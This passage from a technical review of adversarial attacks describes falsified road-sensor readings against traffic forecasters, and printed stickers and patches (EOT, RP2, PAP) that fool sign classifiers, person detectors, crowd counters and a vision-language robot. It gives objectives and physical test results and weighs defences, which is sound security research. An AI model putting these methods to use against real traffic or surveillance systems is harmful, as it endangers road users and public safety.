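Zhang illustrates the attack with one example from PEMS-BAY. The true speed on a five-sensor stretch was 68.1 mph, and the attacker lowered the readings from 68.7 to 58.6 mph, which looks like the start of congestion. The undefended Graph WaveNet then forecast 31 mph. A false drop of about 10 mph lowered the forecast by 37 mph, whereas the same drop in all three readings would lower the invented forecaster's output by only 10 mph.

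For a five-mile trip, the speeds imply these travel times:

| Speed used | Speed (mph) | Time for five miles (minutes) | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| True speed | 68.1 | 4.4 | – |
| False reading, taken at face value | 58.6 | 5.1 | 16% |
| Forecast with no defence | 31 | 9.7 | 120% |
| Forecast after training on this attack | 53.9 | 5.6 | 26% |
| Forecast with VetTraffic | 60.3 | 5.0 | 13% |

Zhang reports that the attack lengthens the estimated trip by 26%, enough to make a navigation service choose another route. The 26% increase corresponds to the adversarially trained model's forecast of 53.9 mph. Without a defence, the estimated time more than doubles.

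Whether the false forecast would divert drivers depends on how fast the other routes are. A 26% increase adds about 70 seconds to this trip, which would matter only if another route was almost as fast. The undefended forecast adds more than five minutes, which could make a much longer detour look worthwhile. Zhang did not connect the forecasts to a routing service, so the diversion is an inference.

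In this example, VetTraffic's forecast is only 1.7 mph above the false reading, so it stops the model from amplifying the false slowdown but recovers little of the true speed. The example is also favourable to the detector, with an error of 7.8 mph compared with an average of 11.9 mph.

### Would one pattern work every day?

Zhang's attack computes a new perturbation for each hour of input, so it is not universal. It may also have the inconsistency that made standard attacks on crowd-flow predictors detectable. If the system forecasts every five minutes, each reading appears in 12 successive inputs, and the attack could need a different false value for that reading in each input.

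*Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (Su, Bao and Zhang, 2026) measured how much weaker an attack becomes when it must give each reading a single false value. The tests used road-occupancy data, in which each number is the share of time that vehicles spend over a sensor, and allowed each reading to change by up to 10%. Without that rule, the strongest attack raised the squared error of a forecaster called TimesNet by 105%, and FGSM raised it by 86%. When FGSM was made to follow the rule by picking one of the conflicting false values for each reading at random, the increase was only 4%.

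They then designed an attack that adds up the gradients from every input containing a reading before choosing that reading's false value. This raised TimesNet's squared error by 15.5%. The average increase across four forecasters was 9.5%, and the increase was about 2% when the attacker computed the perturbation on one model and used it against another.

Even these smaller figures probably overstate what a live attacker could do. Su and colleagues calculated their perturbation from a complete recording. Their method measures the error against the true outcomes, and some of the inputs that contain a given reading also contain later ones. To use it live, an attacker at 8:00 would therefore need to know the traffic at 8:30. The perturbation is also specific to that recording, with a different change for each moment.

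Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun come closest to a universal perturbation for a traffic forecaster in an intermediate step of their attack. They computed a change for each sensor that stays the same as new data arrive. They write that this fixed pattern can mislead a forecaster only if the attacker alters every sensor, which they consider unrealistic. They used it instead to find the sensor where an attack would do the most damage, then computed new perturbations for that sensor in real time. They report no forecast error for the fixed pattern itself, so it is unclear how well one would work across different days.

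A fixed change has an advantage under Zhang's penalties, because subtracting 10 mph from a sensor's readings all day changes the time penalty only at the start and end of the attack. But the spatial penalty still applies at the edges of the falsified stretch, and an operator might inspect the sensors if a road seems 10 mph slow even at three in the morning.

### Could anyone falsify a road sensor?

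Liu, Miranda-Moreno and Sun suggest carrying out the attack physically by driving a vehicle past the chosen sensor. However, one slow car changes only part of a five-minute average, and the attack may require readings that are too high as well as too low.

An attacker might also interfere with the loop's signal. Road authorities have used loop detectors since the early 1960s, according to the National Academies' *Inductive Loop Detectors*. A vehicle above the loop lowers its inductance, a measure of how strongly the coil resists changes in current. A magnetic field from another source could in principle imitate or cancel that effect.

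Researchers have shown that electromagnetic signals can interfere with many other devices, whose wiring acts as an unintended antenna. *Lightweight Detection of Electromagnetic Signal Injection Attacks on Image Sensors* (2026) lists attacks on smartphones, smart speakers, drones, medical implants and power systems, but none on road loops. It notes that attackers can use commercially available equipment.

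Zhang cites three works for the claim that an attacker can do the same to a loop, at low power and without contact. None has road loops in its title. One is about temperature controllers, another about analogue sensors, and the third about detecting interference with sensor systems in general. They make the attack plausible but are not evidence that anyone has done it to a road loop.

UC ITS's *Exploring Sensor Threats and Vulnerabilities in Intelligent Traffic Controllers* describes a University of California project that would investigate the question by trying to deceive loop detectors with an opposing magnetic field. According to the project description, no one had yet studied physical stealth attacks at intersections.

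Hiding or inventing one vehicle would also be much easier than reproducing Zhang's attack. To create a false slowdown, the attacker would have to control the measured speed at more than five places at once, keep the readings consistent with each other, and continue for up to an hour to fill the forecaster's input. Zhang's calculations assume the false speeds are already in the data, so they do not account for these difficulties.

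## How is a printed pattern made to survive distance, light and the camera?

An attacker can target a camera with a printed pattern instead of interfering with a sensor's signal. The printer, daylight, the lens and several layers of software all alter the pattern before it reaches the model. A pattern computed for an image file often stops working as a result, so attackers account for these changes when computing the pattern.

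### From ink to input

| Stage | What happens to the pattern |
|---|---|
| Printing | Ink cannot reproduce every colour on a screen, and two prints of one file can differ |
| Surface and lighting | Gloss, shade and sunlight change its brightness and colour |
| Viewing angle | It tilts and narrows, to about half its width at 60 degrees from head-on |
| Distance | It covers fewer pixels, and details smaller than a pixel average out |
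| Lens and motion | Blur mixes neighbouring areas |
| Sensor | Every pixel gains some random noise |
| Camera software | Automatic settings change exposure, colour and sharpness |
| Compression | JPEG and video formats discard fine detail |
| Cropping and resizing | Software scales the image to the size the model accepts |

Distance causes much of the damage to a printed pattern by erasing fine detail. Suppose a 76 cm wide stop sign spans 76 pixels in a camera's image at 10 metres. At 40 metres it spans only 19, so each pixel covers 4 cm of the sign. Black and white stripes 1 cm wide, which are distinct at 10 metres, then average out to an even grey.

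Kurakin and colleagues tested some of these effects separately on a computer. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the attacks made with FGSM or a simple iterative version of it. Blur, noise and JPEG compression undid up to 80% or 90% of those made with iterative methods. This is probably because a change in brightness affects the whole pattern alike, whereas blur and compression erase the differences between neighbouring pixels that a finely tuned attack depends on.

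### Why a faint pattern is hard to place in a scene

The universal perturbations that Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed slightly change every pixel of a photograph. To reproduce one in a street, an attacker would have to tint the sky, the road and the passing cars, and keep the tint aligned with a moving camera. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017) point out that an attacker who alters a road sign cannot control the background, and that a camera may not register a very faint change.

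Misalignment alone can make a universal perturbation less effective. Xu and Singh (2024), in *Robust Universal Adversarial Perturbations*, rotated a standard universal perturbation by random angles of up to 20 degrees before adding it to photographs. None of the rotated copies they sampled still fooled the network on at least 60% of the images.

*Adversarial camera stickers* (2019) avoids the background problem by putting the pattern on the lens, using a sticker covered in dots, but the attacker then needs physical access to the victim's camera. Most researchers instead gave up on faint perturbations and looked for strong, visible changes to a small part of the scene.

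### Do moving cameras defeat printed attacks?

The first printed attacks were not designed to allow for the camera's effects. Kurakin and colleagues put QR codes in the corners of each printed page, and software used them to straighten the photograph and crop each picture to its original size. This removed most of the effect of angle and distance, but photographing the page still disrupted the finest patterns most. When each pixel value could change by up to 16 on a scale of 0 to 255, photographing restored the correct label to 12.5% of the pictures that FGSM had caused the classifier to mislabel, compared with 72.2% for an iterative attack that targeted the least likely label.

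Iterative attacks survived being printed and photographed no better, and often worse, when the test pictures were limited to those where the digital attack had produced especially high confidence. Kurakin and colleagues suggest that these methods reach high confidence through subtle combinations of pixel values that a photograph destroys. High confidence on a stored image is therefore poor evidence that an attack will work in print.

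In July 2017, Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that adversarial patterns posed little threat to self-driving cars. A car approaching a stop sign records it from many distances and angles. If a pattern fools the detector at only a few of these, the car can still recognise the sign by taking a majority vote over recent frames.

In one experiment, researchers printed clean and attacked pictures of stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres. At 0.5 metres, the YOLO detector found the sign in 65% of the clean prints but only 29% of those altered by an iterative attack. At 1.5 metres, it found the sign in 28% of the clean prints and 27% of the attacked ones, so the attack had almost no effect.

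Distance sometimes strengthened the attack, however. FGSM patterns computed against a sign classifier became more effective at 1.5 metres, probably because they were coarser. Each pattern in the experiment worked best at a particular distance, but none had been designed to work at several. Lu and colleagues left open whether a pattern could mislead a model under most viewing conditions.

About a week later, Athalye (2017) responded in *Robust adversarial inputs*, a post published by OpenAI. Athalye agreed that ordinary attacks are fragile. Enlarging one altered picture of a cat by just 0.2% restored the correct label. But Athalye also produced pictures that fooled the same classifier across a range of scales, rotations and positions, by including those changes when calculating how to alter the picture.

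### Expectation over transformation

The method, expectation over transformation or EOT, computes a pattern that works well on average over many simulated views. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, write the attacker's problem as follows, with slightly different symbols:

$$\max_{x'}\; \mathbb{E}_{t \sim T}\big[\log P(y^* \mid t(x')) - \lambda\, d(t(x'), t(x))\big]$$

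Here $x$ is the original image or surface, $x'$ is the altered one, and $y^*$ is the label the attacker wants. Each $t$ is one view, such as a rotation of 10 degrees in dim light, and the attacker draws views at random from the range $T$. The second term, weighted by $\lambda$, penalises the visible difference $d$ between the altered and original versions in the same view.

The calculation repeats four steps:

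1. Draw a random batch of views.
2. Apply each one to the current pattern and run the model on the results.
3. Work out how a small change to each part of the pattern would affect the score in every view, and average the answers.
4. Change the pattern slightly in the direction that raises the average.

An example with three views and three invented patterns shows how this changes the attacker's choice. The table gives the probability that a model assigns to the attacker's label, but it omits the penalty for visibility.

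| Pattern | Near | Middle | Far | Average logarithm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.99 | 0.20 | 0.05 | −1.54 |
| B | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.51 |
| C | 0.99 | 0.90 | 0.01 | −1.57 |

An attacker who considers only the near view would choose A or C, but EOT selects B. If the model reports any label with a probability above 0.5, A succeeds in one view out of three and loses a majority vote, while B succeeds in all three. C has a higher average probability than B (0.63 compared with 0.60), but the logarithm penalises its near-total failure at long range. C would still win a majority vote by two to one, so the objective is not an exact measure of success against a car that uses the majority label across frames.

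Athalye and colleagues digitally altered 1,000 photographs, and a classifier gave the attacker's chosen label to an average of 96.4% of the randomly transformed copies. They then 3D-printed a turtle and a baseball with altered surfaces. In 100 photographs of each object, taken from different sides, a classifier labelled the turtle "rifle" 82 times and the baseball "espresso" 59 times.

These results refute the general claim that changes of viewpoint defeat printed attacks. They are weaker evidence against the argument about cars, because the simulated camera distance for the turtle varied only from 2.5 to 3.0 units, whereas a sign appears eight times as wide from 5 metres as from 40. Athalye and colleagues also attacked a classifier rather than a detector, which has to find the object first. They report that a wider range of views generally requires a larger change to the object, which makes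 the attack more visible.

### The adversarial patch

EOT finds one pattern for many views of a single object. Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, extended the average to many scenes:

$$\max_{p}\; \mathbb{E}_{x,\,l,\,t}\big[\log P(y^* \mid A(p, x, l, t))\big]$$

The operator $A$ takes a patch $p$, rotates and scales it according to $t$, and pastes it over the photograph $x$ at location $l$. The attacker draws a new photograph, location and transformation each time, so the patch cannot depend on what surrounds it. The patch is a universal perturbation that can change pixels by any amount, but only within the region it covers.

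Brown and colleagues think the patch works because a classifier must assign one label to a scene with several objects, and learns to label the most conspicuous one. A computed patch can be more conspicuous to the network than any real object. In their tests, a patch designed to produce the label "toaster" was far more effective than a picture of a real toaster of the same size. This fits the view that a universal perturbation acts as the signal and the photograph as noise.

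Brown and colleagues computed one version of the patch on five networks at once. They also computed a patch on four networks and showed that it could transfer to the fifth, though a patch has to be larger to work on a network it was not computed on. For the physical test, they printed a patch on an ordinary colour printer and laid it on a table beside a banana. The network's classification changed from "banana", with 97% confidence, to "toaster", with 99%. On a commercial phone app, the patch worked only when it filled much of the picture. They suspect that the colours were partly responsible, because they had not restricted the patch to printable ones. They report no success rate for the printed patch, so the evidence that it works in different scenes comes mainly from the digital tests.

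### Masks and printable colours

Eykholt and colleagues designed their method, Robust Physical Perturbations or RP2, for stickers on road signs. It combines an average over views with two further constraints:

$$\min_{\delta}\; \lambda\|M_x \cdot \delta\|_p + \mathrm{NPS} + \mathbb{E}_{x_i}\big[J\big(f(x_i + T_i(M_x \cdot \delta)),\, y^*\big)\big]$$

The mask $M_x$ has a 1 wherever a sticker may go and a 0 everywhere else, so multiplying by it removes any change to the background or the rest of the sign. The function $T_i$ tilts and scales the stickers to match the sign in image $x_i$, and $J$ measures how far the classifier's answer is from the target label.

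To place the mask, the researchers first let the perturbation cover the whole sign but penalised the total change, which concentrated the changes in the few places where they had the most effect. They then put sticker-shaped masks over those places and recomputed the pattern. They chose shapes that resemble graffiti, which drivers are used to ignoring.

NPS is the non-printability score, which they based on earlier work on printed glasses frames:

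$$\mathrm{NPS} = \sum_{c \in R(\delta)} \; \prod_{q \in P} |c - q|$$

For each colour $c$ in the pattern, the formula multiplies together the distances between $c$ and every colour $q$ that the printer can produce. The product is zero if $c$ matches any of them. Suppose a printer can produce only three greys, with brightness 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9. A pattern colour of 0.5 scores zero, 0.7 scores 0.6 × 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.024, and pure white scores 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.045. The optimiser can reduce the penalty by moving the pattern's colours towards printable ones.

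RP2 also differs from EOT in using photographs of real signs. Athalye and colleagues simulated all the views for EOT, but Eykholt and colleagues argue that simulation can miss physical effects. For RP2, they therefore photographed signs at various distances and angles and in different light, then added simulated crops and changes of brightness.

One classifier labelled a real stop sign with black and white stickers on it as "speed limit 45" in all 15 stationary test positions, up to 40 feet away and at angles of up to 60 degrees, and in 84.8% of the frames sampled from a moving car. The researchers had trained the classifier themselves, knew its weights, and cropped the sign out of each image by hand. When they cropped less precisely, the success rate fell to 70% on average. The stickers are universal across viewpoints, but each set is designed for one type of sign.

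### Detectors and larger patterns

When images are cropped by hand, a person has already found the sign, which is normally the detector's job. In a reply to the sticker results, the sceptics reported that a standard detector still recognised the altered stop signs. Three of them, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017), then tried to build signs that would fool a detector. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, they took frames from 12 videos filmed while approaching stop signs, marked the corners of each sign by hand, and computed one pattern that lowered the detector's average score over all the frames.

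The pattern fooled the detector in new videos when the researchers added it digitally. When printed, two of their three designs fooled it only occasionally, and the design with the most extreme changes worked best. Patterns confined to a small part of the sign mostly failed even when added digitally. The researchers, who had earlier doubted printed attacks, made them work only by very visibly altering the whole face of the sign.

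Lu and colleagues' tests of simple image filters help explain why size matters. When they halved an image's resolution and then restored it, the detector again found all ten signs that carried a faint pattern made for a single image. With one of the patterns made to work in many views, the same filter raised detections only from 1 to 8 out of 110 signs. They suggest that a faint attack adds up many tiny numerical effects, which any disturbance can upset, while a visible one presents shapes that the network recognises.

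Later methods often favour coarse shapes directly, through a penalty called total variation. *Robustness Analysis against Adversarial Patch Attacks in Fully Unmanned Stores* (2025) uses it along with a printability penalty:

$$L_{TV} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\sqrt{h_k^2 + v_k^2}$$

Here $N$ is the number of pixels in the patch, and $h_k$ and $v_k$ are the differences in value between pixel $k$ and its neighbours to the right and below. A row with values 0, 1, 0, 1 has three jumps, while 0, 0, 1, 1 has one, so the penalty is lower for broader stripes, which remain distinct from further away.

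### Can a whole-image perturbation be made robust?

Xu and Singh combined perturbations that cover the entire image with simulated transformations. They transformed only the perturbation, not the photograph, as would happen if a sticker slipped on a lens. They measured robustness as the share of transformed perturbations that still fool the network on at least 60% of images.

An attacker cannot test every possible transformation, so the method estimates this share from a random sample. To be within $\psi$ of the true share with probability $1-\phi$, it needs

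$$n \ge \frac{1}{2\psi^2}\ln\frac{2}{\phi}$$

transformations. With both values at 0.05, this is 200 × ln 40, or 738. The algorithm keeps adjusting the perturbation on each batch of images until the estimated share is high enough.

For rotations of up to 20 degrees, 93.2% of the copies passed with the new method, compared with 69.9% with simple averaging over random images and rotations. With equal computing time, the new method reached 72.9%, so part of the gain came from extra computing.

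The probabilistic guarantee requires a known probability distribution for the transformed perturbations, and Xu and Singh say that it does not cover their tests with rotation and other realistic changes. They had no equipment to print fine transparent stickers, so all their image results are digital and do not show whether the method works through a camera. They did test the method physically by transmitting a perturbation by radio against a system that predicts the state of a wireless channel. It reduced the quality of the predictions by a median of 4.06 decibels, compared with 1.91 for a standard universal perturbation and 1.84 for random noise.

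### Changes that nobody simulated

Averaging over simulated views protects a pattern only against the changes in the simulation. Athalye and colleagues state that EOT gives no guarantee outside the chosen range. Xu and Singh measured how much this matters by computing perturbations with one set of transformations and testing them on others:

| Transformations used to compute the perturbation | Robustness to fog | Robustness to JPEG compression | Robustness to combined rotation, shift, shear, scaling and brightness |
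|---|---|---|---|
| Fog | 95.2% | 3.9% | 0.1% |
| Rotation, shift, shear, scaling and brightness | 70.1% | 37.3% | 86.4% |
| A general mix of spatial, colour and frequency changes | 78.8% | 73.3% | 58.3% |

The perturbation made to withstand fog was almost useless after JPEG compression, which nearly every stored photograph undergoes. The one made with the general mix held up much better under changes outside that mix, but somewhat less well under those the other two sets covered.

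Recent work tries to measure how printing and the camera change a pattern instead of guessing. In *TRAP*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attacked robots that use a vision and language model to decide how to move. They trained a small neural network to predict how the robot's camera would record each printed colour, and used its predictions when computing the patch. To place the patch in the image, they used a homography, a 3 × 3 matrix that maps each point on a flat surface to a pixel and so reproduces perspective. In 5 of 15 trials, a printed patch made a robot pick up a knife instead of the carrot it was told to pick up.

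*Enhancing Visual Task-Redirection Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models via Closed-Loop Optimization* (2026) replaces the neural network with a cubic polynomial, fitted to a photograph of a printed colour chart. Both methods still add random variation because the calibration does not cover every change in light or noise.

Other researchers have measured the range of colours that a printer's inks can produce and kept the pattern inside it. *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception* (2026), which concerns vehicles photographed from almost directly above, suggests that this constraint can help the attacker. Printable palettes are duller and have less fine detail, so the optimiser may favour shapes that survive. However, the results were unclear for two of the models and showed the opposite effect for one.

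*Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World* (2025) optimises the patch in the physical world, using what the camera records, and argues that no digital calculation is enough. Even in an unchanged room, most of the pixel values a camera records vary over time, and printed colours differ from those in the file.

All these measurements tie the pattern to particular equipment. Huang and colleagues assume that the attacker can calibrate for the target robot's own camera. Someone who puts a poster beside a road cannot do this for every passing car, and the light changes by the hour. For the turtle, Athalye and colleagues instead varied the simulated printing and lighting at random, scaling each colour channel by anything from 0.7 to 1.3. A pattern that tolerates so much variation can work with more cameras, but they expected that a more accurate model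 of the printer's colours would have allowed smaller changes to the turtle.

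## Can a printed pattern corrupt a camera-based crowd count?

A crowd count is a sum over hundreds of people, so adding or hiding one person hardly changes it. An attacker has to add a crowd that is not there or hide a large part of a real one. In *Harnessing Perceptual Adversarial Patches for Crowd Counting*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2021) printed a pattern computed to raise the count and photographed it 110 times in places such as schools, cafes and subway stations. A crowd counter that was not used to compute the pattern was wrong by 135 people on average. That counter dates from 2020, and attacks on newer ones seem to have been tested only on stored images.

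### Adding people and hiding them

Crowd counters either sum a density map or locate people one by one, as *Local Information Matters* (2025) explains. To train a density-map model, researchers mark every head in a photograph and replace each mark with a small blur whose values add up to one.

Suppose a model divides a small scene into 12 cells and finds four people on the left. An attacker then hangs a poster on the empty right-hand side:

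| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 0.5 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 0 → 2.5 |
| Row 3 | 0.2 | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0 → 3.5 |

The count rises from 4 to 10. The sum does not limit a cell to the number of people who could physically fit there, so one poster can add dozens or hundreds to the count. Lowering the count is harder. If the model cannot output negative densities, an attacker can at most reduce a cell to zero, and hiding one person subtracts one. In a crowd of 500 that is a change of 0.2%, far less than the counter's ordinary error.

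A detection-based counter counts bounding boxes, so a patch that hides its wearer from the detector also lowers the count by one. *Crowd Scene Analysis using Deep Learning Techniques* (2025) favours density maps for dense crowds, where people partly block each other from view.

### A new patch for each photograph

In *Towards Adversarial Patch Analysis and Certified Defense against Crowd Counting*, Wu, Zou and colleagues (2021) attacked five density-map counters with square patches. Their method, APAM, changes the patch step by step to bring the predicted density map closer to ten times the true one. Each step also keeps part of the previous steps' direction, which helps the search avoid getting stuck.

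They used Part A of ShanghaiTech, a standard collection of crowd photographs. Its test images show 433 people on average, according to Hasan and Peng (2026), in *CrowdCC*. The table gives the average error in people when the attacker has the model's weights:

| Counter | No patch | 20 × 20 pixels | 81 × 81 pixels | 163 × 163 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CSRNet | 68 | 113 | 312 | 464 |
| CAN | 62 | 303 | 386 | 410 |
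| DA-Net | 72 | 102 | 147 | 250 |
| MCNN | 110 | 230 | 318 | 432 |
| CMTL | 101 | 185 | 313 | 403 |

The patches cover from 0.07% to about 5% of the image. When Wu and colleagues set a target of 100 times the true density, the attack fell far short. CSRNet's average error was 533 people, while reaching the target would have meant an error of about 43,000.

These patches are not universal, because the attacker computes "an adversarial patch for each testing image". The black-box results cover five counters, but the researchers computed those patches on three of them together: CSRNet, CAN and DA-Net. Only MCNN and CMTL were new to the attack, and with the 81-pixel patch their errors rose to just 151 and 137.

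Wu and colleagues printed one patch, put it in a shopping mall and took photographs. Compared with the models' normal predictions, the count rose by 983% for CAN, 526% for CSRNet and 252% for DA-Net. MCNN and CMTL predicted almost nobody, although the attack was meant to multiply the count by ten. The researchers attribute this to light, size and location, and describe their physical evaluation as "somewhat weak". The test covers a single place and has no control, such as an ordinary poster of the same size, so it can't separate the effect of the computed pattern from the effect of a large new object in the scene.

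### One patch for many scenes

The attack by Liu and colleagues, called PAP, produces one patch and reuses it. The algorithm goes through a set of crowd photographs, pastes the current patch at a random position and orientation in each, improves it for 25 steps, and carries the result over to the next photograph. It maximises

$$\sum_{i,j} W_{ij}\, f_{ij}(x_{\text{adv}}) + \lambda \sum_{i,j} S_{ij}(x_{\text{adv}})$$

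where $x_{\text{adv}}$ is the photograph with the patch and $f_{ij}$ is the predicted density in one cell. The weight $W_{ij}$ is larger where the model predicts fewer people than are really there. $S_{ij}$ measures how much each area contributes to the count, so the second sum favours patches that attract the model's attention.

In the researchers' own results, maximising the plain sum of densities accounts for most of the patch's effect on other models, although they credit the weights and the attention term. A patch computed this way on CSRNet raised DM-Count's error from 58 to 239 people. Adding the weights brought the error to 240, and adding the attention term brought it to 249.

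Aiming for the highest possible count also avoids a weakness of APAM, whose target multiplies the count by ten and so adds no people in the empty parts of a scene. That may be why PAP's single reused patch did more damage than APAM's patches, which were made for individual photographs. With 81-pixel patches and an attacker who had full knowledge of the model, CSRNet's error was 568 under PAP and 312 under APAM.

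The next table shows how well each PAP patch transferred to other counters on Part A, again as the average error in people:

| Patch computed on | MCNN | CSRNet | CAN | BL | DM-Count | SASNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No patch | 108 | 67 | 60 | 62 | 58 | 53 |
| MCNN | 909 | 70 | 63 | 64 | 62 | 54 |
| CSRNet | 147 | 568 | 213 | 388 | 249 | 56 |
| CAN | 148 | 321 | 513 | 413 | 219 | 56 |
| BL | 119 | 80 | 73 | 1,091 | 520 | 55 |
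| DM-Count | 116 | 88 | 83 | 748 | 751 | 57 |
| SASNet | 113 | 70 | 63 | 70 | 75 | 200 |

Patches transferred well between BL and DM-Count, which differ mainly in their training objective. They barely affected SASNet, the most accurate of the six counters. Liu and colleagues suggest that counters with several parallel branches, such as SASNet and MCNN, are harder to attack with patches made for other designs. An attacker who doesn't know which counter a city uses could therefore cause an error of hundreds of people or almost none.

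The attack also worked when the patch was computed with a different set of photographs. Part A's photographs come from the internet, and Part B's show busy streets in Shanghai. A patch computed with a CSRNet model and Part B photographs still raised DM-Count's error on Part A to 156, compared with 249 for a patch computed with Part A.

SASNet's results with a 40-pixel patch look wrong. Its error was between 106 and 110 whichever model the patch came from, about twice its error with patches four times as large in area that were transferred from other models. Something other than the pattern must have differed between the two tests.

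#### Can the patch hide a crowd?

Liu and colleagues also reversed the objective to lower the count, which is more dangerous for public safety. The effect was small. CSRNet's error rose from 67 to 73 when the attacker had its weights, and BL had the largest increase of any counter, from 62 to 99. Even a blank patch would cause some of this increase, because covering about 1% of the image would hide about four people in an average Part A scene.

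#### The 110 photographs

For the physical test, the researchers computed one patch on CSRNet and fed the photographs to DM-Count, so the attack had to survive printing and a change of model at once. They varied the conditions widely:

- They printed the patch at sizes from 5 to 40 cm and photographed it with an iPhone 11 from 1 to 5 metres away.
- They held it up, stuck it to surfaces as a poster or flag, and cut it into shapes such as a cat or a plane.
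- They took pictures from the side, from above and below, at dusk and in darkness.
- The scenes ranged from empty to very crowded.

DM-Count's average error over these pictures was 135.4 people. This is much better evidence than the shopping-mall test, because the same pattern worked across different scenes and viewpoints. But the researchers give no error for the same scenes without the patch. DM-Count's usual error is 58 people on Part A and 7 on Part B, and some of the photographs showed nobody, so the patch probably caused most of the 135.4-person error. A control poster, ideally an ordinary photograph of a crowd, would still have been useful, since a density-map model might count printed faces too.

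The distances are also short for a surveillance camera. A poster would have to be 4 metres wide to look as large from 50 metres as a 40 cm print does from 5 metres. A banner at a demonstration or on a building could be that wide, but it would be much easier to notice.

### Patterns that people carry

An attacker who wants to lower a detection-based count needs a pattern that hides whoever carries it. In *Fooling automated surveillance cameras*, Thys, Van Ranst and Goedemé (2019) designed a 40 cm square pattern for people to hold in front of their bodies. They pasted it onto pictures of many people, with random changes of angle, size and brightness, and adjusted it to minimise the highest "objectness" score in the image, which is the detector's estimate of how likely a box is to contain any object.

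On stored photographs, the YOLOv2 detector found 26% of the people with the patch pasted on them. It found 87% when the patch was replaced with a square of random noise, so covering part of the body explains only a small share of the effect. A patch designed to minimise the score for "person" was less effective, leaving 78% of people detected. Some patches that lowered this score made the detector report a different object, and one of these patches resembled a teddy bear.

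If 50 people in a crowd of 500 carried the best patch, a counter that otherwise detected everyone would miss about 37 of them, or 7% of the crowd. The researchers also filmed people with a printed copy and wrote that it seemed to work "quite well" when held in the right position, but they gave no success rate. The patch did not transfer well to Faster R-CNN, a detector with a different design.

Huang, Gao and colleagues (2020), in *Universal Physical Camouflage Attacks on Object Detectors*, measured their physical results more carefully. Their patterns disrupt both stages of Faster R-CNN, which first proposes regions that might contain an object and then labels each one. They computed the patterns from 200 pictures of people, simulated the stretching of cloth, and kept each pattern close to a natural image so that it would pass as a print on clothing.

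Volunteers of different sizes then wore the same patterns on their clothes and accessories. With eight patterns, the detector recognised a standing volunteer in 17% of photographs, and one with raised hands in 35%. When ordinary pictures replaced the patterns, both rates were 98%. The crowd-counting tests lack this kind of control. In video of volunteers walking towards the camera, the detector recognised them in 865 of 3,693 frames, or 23%. The patterns worked less well in dim light, at a distance, from the side or with motion blur. The method also worked on two painted cars, which the detector recognised in 24% of 120 photographs.

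These physical tests were white-box. In simulated scenes, patterns computed on one version of Faster R-CNN cut that version's detection rate from 95% to 4%, but another version still detected 78% of people and YOLOv3 detected 69%. Yan and Hu (2026), in *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, try to improve transfer between detectors by attacking several stages of the detector and restricting the patch's colours. They report a higher success rate than that of earlier patches on several detectors. Even a perfect patch of this kind would remove only its wearer from the count, so an attacker who wants to hide a dangerous crowd would need much of the crowd to agree to wear one.

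### Newer counters

Many recent counters use transformers, or predict a point for each head instead of a density map. In *Generative Adversarial Perturbations with Cross-paradigm Transferability on Localized Crowd Counting*, Anisha, Wang and Chellappan (2026) trained a network to generate perturbations that mislead both density-map and point-based models. In one test, they trained it against SASNet on Part A and applied it to UCF-QNRF, whose test images average 719 people. PET and Gramformer, which combine convolutional layers with transformers, were wrong by 757 and 614 people on average, compared with about 100 and 81 on clean UCF-QNRF images in *CrowdCC*.

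SASNet had resisted patches, but perturbations from a network trained against P2PNet, a point-based counter, gave it an average error of 606. However, Anisha and colleagues computed these errors on stored images and aimed for changes that people would not notice, which a printer and camera would largely erase. The trained network also works on a new dataset, but this does not show that one fixed pattern would.

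Nobody seems to have published a physical test of a printed pattern against a transformer-based crowd counter. The nearest work concerns detectors and classifiers. Alam (2025), in *Adversarial Attention Deficit*, used one patch to direct a transformer's attention to a second patch that contained the attack. This reduced detection accuracy to zero on two standard datasets, one of which contains footage of pedestrians from several cameras. *Vision Transformers* (2025) tested whether patches made for convolutional detectors also mislead transformer classifiers, and left printed patches to future research.

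#### Blur and bad weather

Researchers know much more about how current counters handle ordinary image problems. Hasan and Peng's *CrowdCC*, published in October 2026, tested 26 counters on 2,432 photographs with 23 kinds of simulated damage, each at three levels of severity. Blurring distant parts of the scene raised the average error most, by 99%. Overexposed highlights raised it by 86%, haze by 84%, random noise by 82% and shadows by only 12%. The five pure transformer models were among the least affected, with typical increases of 12% to 18%, compared with up to 30% for other designs.

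None of this measures resistance to an attacker, because nobody chose the damage to make a particular model fail. Adding distracting textures, objects and crowd-like patterns to a scene raised CSRNet's error by 8% on average in *CrowdCC*, whereas the computed PAP patch raised it by about 750% on Part A. Good performance in haze or blur also doesn't protect a counter from a patch that remains visible. Hasan and Peng describe the benchmark as a controlled stress test and warn that its rankings may not carry over even to naturally damaged photographs.

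### What the defences guarantee

#### Keeping a few random pixels

Wu and colleagues proposed a defence called randomised ablation. It keeps $k$ randomly chosen pixels of the image, blanks out the rest and trains the counter on what remains. If none of the chosen pixels lies in the patch, the attacked image and the clean one become identical, and so does the count. For an image of $d$ pixels and a patch of $n$, the chance of this is

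$$\binom{d-n}{k}\Big/\binom{d}{k} \approx \left(1-\frac{n}{d}\right)^k$$

A patch that covers 1% of the image misses one random pixel with probability 0.99 and misses all of 45 such pixels with probability 0.99⁴⁵, or 64%. For $k$ = 45, Wu and colleagues calculate that the chance of missing every chosen pixel is 97.5% for the smallest patch in their tests and 18.3% for the largest. The guarantee covers only this chance and puts no limit on the error when a chosen pixel falls in the patch.

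Their results for MCNN compare ablation with adversarial training, in average error:

| Patch | No defence | Adversarial training | Randomised ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
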